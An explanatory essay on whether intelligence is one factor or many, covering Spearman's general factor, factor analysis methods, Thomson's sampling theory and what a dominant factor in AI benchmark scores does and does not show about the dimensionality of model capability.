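# General intelligence as one factor or many: models of correlated abilities and the dimensionality of AI capability

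## Correlated abilities and what "one dimension" can mean

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904. At a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow, he collected the boys' rankings in classics, French, English, mathematics and musical ability, and tested how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. Boys who ranked high on one measure usually ranked high on the others.

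Spearman measured the agreement between the lists with correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in perfect step, around 0 when high scores on one go with neither high nor low scores on the other, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Classics correlated at 0.83 with French and 0.70 with mathematics. Surprisingly, musical ability correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with the ability to tell two notes apart (0.40). All fifteen pairs of measures correlated positively. Spearman concluded that these activities drew on one common function, or at least one common group of functions. Psychologists have disputed that inference ever since.

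Five invented pupils and three tests, each marked out of ten, are enough to show what such data look like.

| Pupil | Arithmetic | Vocabulary | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 9 | 8 | 8 | 25 |
| Ben | 7 | 9 | 6 | 22 |
| Cara | 6 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Dov | 5 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Eve | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Without the totals, this table is a score matrix, with one row per person and one column per test. Arithmetic and vocabulary correlate at 0.86, arithmetic and memory at 0.78, and vocabulary and memory at 0.40. When all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another, as these do, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. A positive manifold makes totals useful for predicting scores on individual tests. If we guess that the pupil with the higher total in any pair did better on a given test, we are right in 26 of the 30 possible comparisons. The guess fails for Ben and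 Cara on memory, where Cara scored higher despite a total four points lower.

Real test batteries behave much like this. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports that when 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests, all 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive and large. But *g versus c* points to an archive of hundreds of correlation matrices from intelligence tests, many of which contain low, zero or negative correlations among the items. It suggests that the fault may lie with a few bad items, which test-makers should remove. That may often be true, but a test-maker who removes every item that fails to correlate with the others will end up with a positive manifold regardless of how mental abilities are actually related.

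### A summary and a cause

Statisticians summarise a positive manifold with a general factor, roughly a weighted total that captures as much as possible of what the tests share. Psychologists call it *g*, and it is usually estimated to account for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people in test performance. The broadest check outside the West, *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, covered 97 samples and 52,340 people, and the first factor explained an average of 45.9 percent of the variance in scores. Seventy-one of the samples unambiguously yielded a single factor, and 23 of the other 26 yielded several factors that shared one higher factor.

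The exact percentage depends partly on the method. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, the first principal component, which is closely related to the general factor, accounted for 55 percent of the variance in four tests, while a general factor fitted to the same tests accounted for 40 percent. Percentages from different studies should therefore be compared with care. They also describe differences between people, not how much any one person's thinking depends on *g*. A figure of 45 percent means that narrower abilities, luck and error account for more than half of the differences on a typical test.

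Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, distinguish two meanings of *g*. Psychometric *g* is the general factor extracted from test correlations, taken only as a statistical summary. Causal *g* would be a single real property of a mind that explains why its test scores are correlated. McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, draw nearly the same distinction and complain that researchers on intelligence tests regularly blur it. They compare *g* to horsepower, which predicts a lot about a car but results from fuel, ignition, exhaust, cooling and other systems working together, and is not itself a part of the engine.

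Psychometric *g* depends little on which tests are used to measure it. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that when a large group of people takes two different and varied sets of tests, the two resulting *g* factors correlate highly. *g* also tends to be the part of test performance most closely associated with life outcomes. This stability and usefulness do not establish that *g* is a real property of the mind, and the same review describes the cause of the correlations between tests as still a mystery. Researchers have proposed processing speed, working memory, brain size and the efficiency of neurons, among other candidates. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that these matter a good deal for intelligence, but observe that none is generally accepted as the single cause.

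The difficulty is one of logic as much as of missing data, because a common cause would produce a positive manifold, but other mechanisms might too. Tests could correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small components, or because growth in one ability aids growth in others during childhood, which van der Maas and colleagues call mutualism. If causal *g* exists, raising it would raise performance on every test that depends on it, whereas if *g* is only a summary, there is nothing to raise directly, and a teacher would have to work on particular abilities and see what followed.

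### Three claims about one dimension

Someone who says that intelligence is one-dimensional could be making any of three claims. The predictive claim is that one number predicts, with decent accuracy, who will score higher across a wide range of tests. The causal claim is that one underlying property, causal *g*, produces the scores. The within-mind claim is that when one ability of a single mind rises or falls, its other abilities rise or fall with it.

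The predictive claim can be true while both of the others are false. Van der Maas and colleagues imagine a survey of small lakes in which every measure of water quality, plant life and animal life correlates positively with every other. One number would rank the lakes well, but ecologists can explain such correlations by the way species affect one another, without positing a hidden "lake quality". The ranking also wouldn't show how any one lake changes. Even if lakes with more fish had clearer water, adding fish to one of them could make its water cloudier.

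In humans, the evidence for the predictive claim is strong, but the causal claim is open. The within-mind claim has been studied much less, perhaps because people assume it follows from the rest. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that it does not. They imagine Einstein answering a test item that asks for the next number in the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out some rules, sees that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. This account doesn't include general intelligence, because the concept describes how people differ from one another. On their analysis, "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" compares Einstein with somebody else rather than describing his mind. Height is different, because adding to Einstein's height with platform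 shoes could let him reach the same shelf as a taller person.

Simulations by Peter Molenaar and co-workers, described by Borsboom and colleagues, support this argument. They gave each simulated person a different mental structure, with one factor for some, two for others, and so on. A model with only one or two factors still fitted the whole group's scores at any given moment extremely well, even when most individuals had a different structure. A clean general factor across people is therefore weak evidence that each person's abilities form a single unit.

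The philosopher Naftali Weinberger disputed the separation in 2015, replying that if a variable of this kind is a cause at all, it must be a cause within the individual. *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), written in answer, credits him with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind such models are. If Weinberger is right, data about differences between people could not settle the causal claim alone.

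Testing the within-mind claim requires measuring the same people many times. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, had 101 adults aged 20 to 31 do nine tasks of perceptual speed, working memory and episodic memory (memory for word lists, pairings and positions) on about 100 separate days. They then asked whether a person who did unusually well on one task on a given day also did unusually well on the others. The general factor was much weaker within people than between them, and weaker still once the researchers removed slow trends such as improvement with practice. With the trends removed, perceptual speed had almost no relation to the general factor (its loading, which measures the strength of that relation, was −0.06). For almost all the tasks, using the correlations between people to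 predict one person's daily ups and downs worked no better than guessing that person's own average every time.

This counts against the within-mind claim, but only on the scale of days. Daily fluctuations in young adults reflect things like sleep and motivation. As a child grows up over ten years, abilities might well improve one another even if they vary separately from day to day.

### Benchmarks as tests, models as test-takers

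An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks might be several hundred math problems with known solutions, or bugs in real software that a model has to fix. Researchers usually record the percentage of tasks a model gets right. The results form a score matrix like the table of pupils, with AI models in the rows and benchmarks in the columns, so researchers can apply the same statistics to it.

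Several studies of language models find a general factor that looks even more dominant than the human one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75 percent of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that the first principal component explains 79.4 percent of the variance among frontier models. Differences in the models' release dates and sizes may explain part of the gap with people.

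Each of the three claims has a counterpart for AI models. The predictive claim becomes the claim that a model which leads on most benchmarks will probably lead on the next one. The causal claim would require a single property of models that drives all their scores. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests a possible one. Language models all learn by predicting internet text, so how well a model has learned to do that may outweigh everything else. The within-mind claim becomes the claim that training which improves one model's mathematics will also improve its coding or its translation. A score matrix in which each model appears once cannot test that, for the same reason that the table of pupils cannot show what would happen to Eve's memory if somebody taught her arithmetic. But developers, unlike psychologists, can change one model,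 keep a copy of the original, and test both.

What does a dominant factor in benchmark scores show about whether AI capability is one-dimensional, in each of these senses? The answer matters because, as *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) observes, AI researchers now routinely describe progress by calling one model more intelligent than another. Some research also formally ranks models on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates one capability number per model from its scores on many benchmarks. The number predicts those scores well, but the paper states that one model may be better at coding and another at understanding images. Predicting scores well is enough for a rough ranking, but a buyer with a particular job in mind needs to know how often a lower-ranked model does better than a higher-ranked one.

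Forecasters who extend a trend in capability scores to predict what future models will be able to do also assume that skills which rose together in past models will keep doing so. That assumption is much safer if one cause drives all the skills than if developers happened to improve them all at once. Regulators face a similar problem with higher stakes. A rule that imposes duties on every model above some general score will catch the dangerous ones only if dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer systems, rise with the score. If a developer can train such a skill to a high level in an otherwise middling model, the rule will miss that model.

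## How factor analysis turns correlations into factors

Factor analysis starts with an assumption about what produces test scores. In the simplest version, which goes back to Spearman's 1904 study, each person has a level on one unobserved variable, the factor, and each test score combines that level with something specific to the test. The analyst uses only the correlations between tests to estimate how much each part contributes to the scores.

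### One factor and four tests

Put every test on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). The one-factor model is then

score on a test = *a* × *F* + *s*

where *F* is the person's level on the factor, also scaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The number *a* is the test's loading, which is the same for everybody. The specific part *s* covers whatever else affects the score, including luck on the day. The model assumes that specific parts correlate neither with the factor nor with one another, so the factor is the only reason why any two tests correlate.

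On this scale, the correlation between two tests is the average, over all the people, of one score times the other. Multiplying out (*a*₁*F* + *s*₁)(*a*₂*F* + *s*₂) gives four terms. Three of them contain a specific part multiplied by something it does not correlate with, so they average zero. The fourth is *a*₁*a*₂*F*², and *F*² averages 1. Therefore

correlation of two tests = *a*₁ × *a*₂

Multiplying a score by itself in the same way shows that the test's variance, which is 1, equals *a*² plus the variance of the specific part. So a test with a loading of 0.9 gets 81 percent of its variance from the factor and 19 percent from the specific part.

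Suppose that tests A, B, C and D have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their correlations form a small multiplication table.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| D | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

An analyst who had only this table could recover the loadings. Multiplying A's correlations with B and C and dividing by the correlation between B and C gives 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, which is the square of A's loading, 0.9. With three tests, each loading can be calculated in only one way, so nothing can contradict the result unless it is an impossible number. With a fourth test, the analyst can also calculate A's loading from B and D, or from C and D, and the answers have to agree if a single factor explains the correlations.

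Spearman turned this requirement into a test of the model. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and for each split we multiply the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other:

- AB and CD: 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024
- AC and BD: 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024
- AD and BC: 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

If one factor accounts for all the correlations among four tests, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings on that factor. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each split, multiplying the two pairs' correlations gives the product of all four loadings, so the three results must be equal. The differences between them, which psychologists call tetrad differences, are then zero. In Spearman's school data, the three products for classics, French, mathematics and music are close to equal, at 0.423, 0.399 and 0.422.

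Later batteries often failed the test. In a Scottish sample that took a version of the Wechsler adult intelligence scale, vocabulary correlated at 0.72 with general information, and block design at 0.58 with object assembly. The product of these correlations is 0.418, while the other two ways of pairing the four tests each give 0.144. One factor cannot produce that pattern. At least one pair, the verbal tests or the puzzles, must share something that the other pair lacks. A factor shared by only some of the tests in a set is called a group factor. Spearman resisted the idea at first but had reluctantly accepted it by 1927.

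### Factors and principal components

In the four-test example, the squared loadings are 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36, which add up to 2.30. The four tests have a total variance of 4, so the factor explains 57.5 percent of it.

Many studies report a different number, taken from principal component analysis. A principal component is a weighted total of the observed scores. The first component uses the weights that give this total the largest possible variance, with the squared weights summing to 1. Each later component is chosen the same way but must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and there are as many components as tests. The variance of each component is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues in the example are 2.69, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.27, which add up to 4 apart from rounding. The first-component share is the percentage of total score variance captured by the first principal component, which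 here is 2.69 divided by 4, or about 67 percent.

From the same table of correlations, the factor accounts for 57.5 percent of the variance and the first principal component for 67 percent. The component's share is larger because it is built from the test scores themselves, so it includes some of the variance specific to each test, which the factor model separates out. This also distorts the loadings. Tests A to D correlate with the component at 0.89, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.73, and the weakest tests have the most inflated loadings. Multiplying the loadings of C and D gives a predicted correlation of 0.58 between them, but the actual correlation is 0.42.

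*Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, a Personality Project textbook chapter by the psychologist William Revelle, includes a six-test version of this example. The first component accounts for just over 52 percent of the variance and the factor for 45 percent. Component loadings are substantially inflated when there are fewer than five to ten tests per component, and the inflation fades as tests are added.

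In the simplest case, where *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the factor's share of the variance is *r* and the first component's share is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*. Four tests that all correlate at 0.40 would give 40 percent and 55 percent. UK Biobank researchers obtained exactly these two figures from their four tests, so the method alone could account for the difference. With ten tests that all correlate at 0.75, the shares would be 75 and 77.5 percent, and the choice of method would hardly matter. Shares obtained by different methods are therefore least comparable when the tests are few and weakly correlated.

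### How many factors to keep

A computer will extract as many components as there are tests, so the analyst has to decide how many to keep. Kaiser's rule, named after the American psychologist Henry Kaiser, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. Each test has a variance of 1, so a component with an eigenvalue below 1 accounts for less variance than a single test. In the four-test example, the rule correctly keeps one component.

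The rule of keeping components with eigenvalues above 1 does badly on real data. Revelle's chapter reports that it tends to keep about a third as many components as there are tests, whatever the true structure, and recommends against it. The rule fails partly because chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 even when the tests have nothing in common. If we fill a table of 40 people and 10 tests with random numbers, the largest eigenvalue will usually be near 2.

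Parallel analysis corrects for this. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real one, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed the random ones. This rule is much better, but in a very large sample the random eigenvalues all approach 1, so small factors pass that would have failed in a smaller sample.

The number of factors is also a poor guide to whether one of them dominates. For a classic set of 24 mental tests that Karl Holzinger and Frances Swineford collected in the 1930s, parallel analysis suggests four components. The eigenvalues drop steeply after the first and level off after the fourth, so according to Revelle's chapter, one could argue strongly for either one factor or four. Another criterion gives one factor if the analyst assumes that each test reflects a single factor, and four if each test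 may reflect two or three. The battery has a large general factor and several smaller ones, and the choice between one and four depends partly on how much detail the analyst wants.

Factors can also appear for reasons unrelated to ability. In a simulation in the same chapter, nine right-or-wrong items all depend equally on one factor and differ only in difficulty, with pass rates between 4 and 96 percent. Parallel analysis of the ordinary correlations finds two factors, one for the easier items and one for the hardest. Few people fail an easy item and few pass a hard one, which limits how strongly the two items can correlate. Using a correlation designed for right-or-wrong items removes the false second factor.

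### Rotation

Once an analyst keeps two or more factors, the correlations no longer determine what the factors are. The statistician Harry Harman's analysis of eight body measurements is an example. Before rotation, the first factor has high loadings on all eight measurements and looks like overall size. It explains 55 percent of the variance. The second explains 19 percent and separates height and limb length from weight and width.

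Each measurement can be plotted as a point on a graph, with its two loadings as coordinates. Turning the axes about 33 degrees gives every point new coordinates but leaves the points where they were. One factor then loads mainly on height and limbs, and the other mainly on weight and girth. Revelle's chapter labels them "lankiness" and "stockiness".

| | Size | Height versus width | Lankiness | Stockiness |
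|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.88 | −0.24 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Weight | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.93 |

To get the correlation between height and weight from either pair of factors, we multiply the two variables' loadings on each factor and add the products. Both pairs give 0.47. They also give the same values for every other correlation, and each pair explains 74 percent of the variance. But the rotated factors individually explain 42 and 33 percent, and neither is a general factor of size.

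This was an orthogonal rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated. An oblique rotation lets them correlate, which often makes the loadings easier to read. For the body measurements, height then loads at 0.87 on one factor and 0.08 on the other, weight loads at 0.01 and 0.94, and the two factors correlate at 0.46. The general tendency of big people to be big all over now appears in the correlation between the factors instead of in the loadings.

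Shalizi, a statistician, argues in *Factor Models in Statistics* (2015) that any reason for preferring one set of axes has to come from knowledge other than the correlations, since every rotation predicts the same data. The standard rotation options in software also affect whether a general factor appears. An older criterion, quartimax, tends to produce one, and Kaiser designed the popular varimax rotation partly to avoid that. So when a study finds no general factor after a varimax rotation, the choice of rotation may explain the result.

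### From Thurstone's separate abilities to a hierarchy

The best-known dispute over rotation was about human intelligence. In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave people 56 tests and rejected Spearman's single factor. He rotated his factors towards what he called simple structure, in which each test loads on few factors and each factor on a limited set of tests. He identified seven primary mental abilities: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, memory, perceptual speed and inductive reasoning.

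Some of these factors were easier to interpret than others. In *Factorial Studies of Intelligence* (1941), Louis and Thelma Thurstone reported that the perceptual speed factor had appeared again in a new set of tests, but that they still could not interpret it satisfactorily in psychological terms.

Thurstone at first kept the factors uncorrelated and took the results as a refutation of Spearman. A reanalysis then showed that a general factor could explain the same data as well. When Thurstone later allowed the primary abilities to correlate, the correlations were positive, so researchers could factor-analyse the abilities themselves. Goodman did this in *Factorial Analysis of Thurstone's Seven Primary Abilities* (1943) with the scores of 170 first-year engineering students, and found a general factor along with reasoning, verbal and, tentatively, memory factors. The Thurstones had already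 found a general factor in eighth-graders.

A higher-order model combines the two descriptions. Tests load on group factors, the group factors correlate, and a general factor above them accounts for their correlations. Revelle's chapter illustrates the arithmetic with an invented battery of nine tests. Its three group factors have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on *g*, so by the product rule they correlate at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. A test that loads 0.8 on the first group factor has a loading of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 on *g*. That group factor explains 64 percent of the test's variance. *g* accounts for 52 of those percentage points, and the group factor alone accounts for the other 12.

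The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the most widely used model of human abilities, arranges them in three levels. As summarised in *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics*, *g* is at the top, above about eight broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, working memory, processing speed and comprehension-knowledge (roughly, what a person has learned). Below those are more than 80 narrow abilities. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give one-on-one now follow this theory.

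Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is named after three psychologists who disagreed about general intelligence, or *g*. McGrew (2023) recounts in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* that the test author Richard Woodcock negotiated the joint name with John Horn and John Carroll in 1999 because two test publishing projects needed a common vocabulary. Horn thought *g* was a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain. Carroll thought it might well be biological, but wrote that the question remained whether it was "merely a mathematical artifact". Raymond Cattell preferred several general capacities to one. McGrew, who worked with both Horn and Carroll for many years, now recommends speaking of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theories in the plural. Psychologists can therefore build tests on the same hierarchy of abilities without agreeing on whether *g*, the factor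 at the top, corresponds to anything real.

### Bifactor models and omega hierarchical

In a higher-order model, *g* affects a test only through a group factor, so all tests in a group must depend on *g* and on whatever is specific to that group in the same ratio. A bifactor model drops this restriction. Every test loads directly on *g* and on one group factor, and the group factors are uncorrelated with *g* and with one another. A vocabulary test can then depend heavily on *g* and barely on the verbal factor, while a spelling test does the reverse.

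Bifactor models usually fit better than higher-order models. In *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model*, Cucina and Byle (2017) assembled 166 comparisons from 58 datasets with 1.7 million test-takers, and the bifactor model fit better in more than 90 percent of them. But a higher-order model is a bifactor model with extra restrictions, so it can never fit the raw data more closely, and the usual corrections for the bifactor model's greater flexibility are imperfect. In a simulation by other researchers that Cucina and Byle describe, the bifactor model fit better 64 to 83 percent of the time even when the data came from a higher-order model. Cucina and Byle argue that this bias is too small to explain a rate near 100 percent in real data.

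In *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024) compared the bifactor and higher-order models with a third, a network model in which abilities affect one another directly and there is no general factor. They generated 1,000 datasets from each model, using values taken from the Wechsler adult scale, and fitted all three models to every dataset. The results from the network data resembled what researchers see in real data, including the bifactor model fitting better than the higher-order one, while the results from the bifactor data did not. A better fit for the bifactor model is therefore good evidence against the strict higher-order model but rather weak evidence for the bifactor model itself.

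Both models allow an estimate of how well a total score measures *g*. The usual measure is omega hierarchical, the proportion of the total score's variance that comes from the general factor. For the nine-test battery above, the loadings on *g* add up to 4.38, whose square is 19.2. The total score has a variance of 28.0, so omega hierarchical is 19.2/28.0, or 0.69.

For the same nine tests, *g* explains only 25 percent of the variance in the individual scores, and the first component explains just over 35 percent. The figure for the total score is higher, at 69 percent, because the parts due to *g* reinforce one another when the scores are added, while the specific parts partly cancel out. A paper could truthfully report that a general factor accounts for 69 percent of the variance or for 25 percent, and a reader who did not check whether the figure referred to total or individual scores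 would come away with very different ideas about how one-dimensional the battery is.

### What positive correlations guarantee

If all the tests in a set correlate positively, the first principal component must have positive weights on all of them. To that extent, some critics of *g* are right to argue that a general factor is a mathematical certainty.

To see why, recall that the computer is looking for the weighted total with the largest variance. For two tests with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, that variance is

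*w*₁² + *w*₂² + 2*w*₁*w*₂*r*

With more tests, the variance has one squared term for each test and one product term for each pair. If some weights were positive and others negative, switching the negative ones to positive would leave the squared terms unchanged and make every negative product term positive, because every *r* is positive. The variance would go up, so the original weights cannot have been the best ones. The best weights cannot include a zero either, because raising it slightly would add more variance than it took away.

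This is a special case of the Perron-Frobenius theorem in linear algebra. Shalizi applies it to factor models as well as components, and concludes that the result, which readers may call a "general factor", must exist whenever the correlations are all positive and someone uses a factor model. Finding one adds no evidence beyond the positive correlations themselves.

The theorem guarantees that the first component's weights are positive, but it doesn't determine how much variance the component captures. If ten tests all correlate at 0.05, the first component has positive weights on every test but captures only 14.5 percent of the variance, compared with 10 percent if the tests were uncorrelated. Six tests in two groups of three, with correlations of 0.60 within each group and 0.05 between groups, also have a first component with all positive weights. It captures 39 percent of the variance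 and the second component captures 34 percent, so it would be wrong to call the battery one-dimensional. If the correlations between the groups rose to 0.50, the first component would capture 62 percent and the second 12 percent.

A positive manifold also does not guarantee that the one-factor model fits. In the first section, the five invented pupils' scores in arithmetic, vocabulary and memory had correlations of 0.86, 0.78 and 0.40. The method above gives arithmetic a loading of about 1.3, which is impossible because a loading here is a correlation between a test and the factor, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. The model can fail in many more ways when there are more tests. With 24 tests, for example, it has to reproduce 276 correlations with 24 loadings.

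The critics' argument therefore shows that a first component with positive weights is unremarkable. But it does not undermine the findings that this component is several times larger than the next one and that the tetrad differences are close to zero, since both results could have been different.

### What correlations cannot settle

Even a perfect fit does not show whether the correlations come from a common cause, overlapping components or mutualism. Godfrey Thomson argued for overlapping components in 1916, but the problem is general. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) shows that simple networks of interacting variables generate data that fit factor models, and *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026) describes how to rewrite a factor model as an equivalent network.

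Two separate abilities can merge into one factor over time if they influence each other. VanderWeele and Batty (2020), in *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects*, studied factors that affect each other from one period to the next. Suppose, for example, that each year a person's verbal level becomes 70 percent of last year's verbal level plus 30 percent of last year's mathematical level, and vice versa for mathematics. The gap between the two shrinks to 40 percent of its size every year, so after five years only 1 percent remains. A researcher who tests everybody at that point will find a single factor, even though there are two abilities that still affect each other.

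VanderWeele and Batty prove that this happens whenever two such factors affect each other, or one affects the other, and the process settles to a stable spread of differences between people. The proof requires new shocks to fade over time, which they admit may not always be realistic. If new events keep pushing verbal and mathematical levels apart, the two factors will correlate without merging. Still, although finding two factors in scores from a single occasion is evidence against one dimension, two interacting factors might also produce scores that look like one factor.

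Researchers can learn more by also using data other than the test scores. If a factor is the only thing connecting a set of tests to some later outcome, the outcome must correlate with each test in proportion to that test's loading. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020) builds on implications of this kind. Suppose the factor behind tests A to D correlates at 0.50 with success in a job. The four tests should then correlate with success at 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. If test D correlated at 0.55, the factor could not be the only connection between the tests and success, even though the correlations among the four tests fit the one-factor model perfectly.

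## Two older explanations: a common cause and overlapping components

In the 1920s Spearman explained the general factor by supposing that every mental task draws on a single supply of mental energy, and that each kind of task also has its own engine. People with more energy would do better on all tests, and differences in the engines would account for the specific part of each score. Energy was only a metaphor, though, and Eysenck (1987), in *Thomson's "Bonds" or Spearman's "Energy"*, calls Spearman quite vague on this point, despite preferring his theory to its main rival.

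Eysenck tried to supply the missing physiology. The brain makes up about 2 percent of body weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Two research groups had found correlations of around 0.6 between IQ and the rate at which brain regions consume glucose. He conceded that the samples were small and included many people with dementia or other diseases.

### The case for a common cause

Later theorists replaced energy with things researchers can measure. The American psychologist Arthur Jensen, the best-known modern defender of *g*, favoured the speed of mental operations, and Eysenck favoured how efficiently neurons transmit signals. Others have proposed working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it.

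Jensen thought the common cause was something like speed, which affects every mental process without being one itself. He did not think of *g* as an ability that people use when they take a test. In a passage from his 1998 book, quoted in *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016), he wrote that we could discover a mental process by observing one person, but a factor only by observing several. *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook* (Deary, Cox and Ritchie, 2016) compares the kind of cause Jensen proposed to a worn cassette player, which makes every tape sound worse, whatever flaws the tape already has.

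Perhaps the best argument for a common cause is that *g* depends little on the choice of tests. Eysenck describes a 1987 check by the psychologist Robert Thorndike, who used 65 tests from research on air crew. Thorndike divided 48 of the tests into six sets of eight. He added each of the other 17 tests to every set in turn and calculated its loading on the general factor each time. The loadings agreed well from set to set, with a median correlation of 0.85. If *g* were a by-product of the researcher's choice of tests, we would expect it to change more when the tests changed.

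Jensen also pointed out that a test's *g* loading depends more on what the test demands than on its subject matter. Repeating a list of digits backwards has a higher loading than repeating it forwards, although the digits are the same. Vocabulary tests and Raven's matrices, which are abstract pattern puzzles, have almost no content in common, yet both load heavily on *g*.

This account does not identify the cause. A variable identical to *g* would correlate with it almost perfectly after correction for measurement error, and no candidate comes close without raising a further problem. Kovacs and Conway report that simple laboratory tasks generally correlate with IQ at less than 0.30. After correction for samples whose members were too similar in ability, Eysenck cites correlations above 0.60 between IQ and choice reaction time, which is how quickly people respond to one of several signals.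 But even a correlation of 0.60 would leave 64 percent of the variance unexplained. Speed may not be a single thing either. Deary and Okely note that the label covers some tests whose items take seconds and others whose items take tens of milliseconds.

Working memory is a better candidate for the common cause. One meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.85 between working memory and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, while another found a correlation of only 0.48 between working memory and *g*. According to Deary and colleagues, both figures come from the same data, and the correlation with *g* rises substantially under different modelling assumptions. However, a good working-memory test is a demanding task that uses several processes, and scores on different working-memory tests are also positively correlated with one another. Even if *g* were working memory, we would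 still have to explain why those tests correlate.

Biological measures explain less of the variance in *g*. The condition of the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect its regions, accounts for about 10 percent, and adding other brain measures raised the figure to 20 percent in a study of older people. Deary and colleagues expect better tools to raise it further, but they see no reason why one biological property should account for all of it. They tested this idea on the Lothian Birth Cohort 1936, a group of Scots born that year. A model in which brain size and a genetic score for educational attainment both influenced *g*, with some additional effects on narrower abilities, fit the data well. On this view, *g* could be a single property with many causes, as body weight is. The failure to find one biological variable behind *g* would then not count against causal *g*, although the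 model's good fit does not show that the view is right.

### Thomson's overlapping components

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to argue that test scores could look just as Spearman described without any general cause. In his example, each test score is the total of several dice, and some dice count towards more than one test. Two tests that share dice will correlate, even though each die falls independently, because a high throw on a shared die raises both totals.

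In the developed version, which psychologists call sampling theory, the mind contains a very large number of small components. Thomson called them bonds and deliberately left open what they were. They might include genes, pieces of information, practised skills and habits of thought. Each test draws on a random selection of bonds, and some tests draw on more than others.

Suppose there are *N* components, all equally important. People's levels on them are independent of one another, and each has a variance of 1. Test A draws on a fraction *p* of the components and test B on a fraction *q*. A's score is then the sum of *pN* independent components, so its variance is *pN*, and in the same way B's variance is *qN*. Because the selections are random, a fraction *p* of B's components will on average also belong to A, so the tests share *pqN* components. The covariance of the two scores, which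 is the average product of their distances from their means, equals the number of shared components. To get the correlation, we divide the covariance by the two standard deviations, which are the square roots of the variances:

*r* = *pqN* / (√(*pN*) × √(*qN*)) = √(*pq*)

If there are 1,000 components, a test that uses 60 percent of them draws on 600 and a test that uses 40 percent draws on 400. On average they share 240. The test scores have standard deviations of 24.5 and 20, so their correlation is 240 divided by the product of the two, or 0.49, which is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4.

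Since √(*pq*) is √*p* times √*q*, the expected correlation between any two tests is the product of one number for each test, as in the one-factor model, with √*p* as the loading. Tests A to D in the previous section had loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Four tests that drew on 81, 64, 49 and 36 percent of the components would be expected to produce the same table of correlations. The three products of paired correlations would again be 0.3024, so the tetrad differences are expected to be zero. Spearman's test would therefore indicate a single factor, even though the model contains only a thousand small, unrelated causes.

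The tetrad differences vanish only on average, because two tests may happen to share more or fewer components than expected. With 1,000 components, the correlation in the 60 and 40 percent example typically differs from 0.49 by about 0.02. With 10 components, it typically differs by about 0.16, and many sets of four tests would fail Spearman's test. Sampling theory therefore produces a clean general factor only if there are a great many components. It can also produce group factors if the components form pools on which some tests draw more heavily than others. Thomson came to accept such pools and thought education and experience did most to create them.

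Sampling theory also explains Jensen's best evidence, the stable loadings that Thorndike found. A test that draws on 60 percent of the components correlates at √0.6, or about 0.77, with the total of all the components, whatever other tests are in the battery. Any large and varied battery would yield a general factor close to that total, so the test's loading would be close to 0.77 in each. Eysenck rejected sampling theory but granted that it explained Thorndike's results as well as Spearman's theory did.

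### Is *g* a myth?

In a 2007 essay, *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi used Thomson's idea to simulate people with some three thousand independent abilities. He made up tests that drew on these abilities, ran a factor analysis on the scores, and found a strong general factor. He accepted that *g* can be defined and that it describes the correlations between tests well, but he called it a myth that this reveals what produces them.

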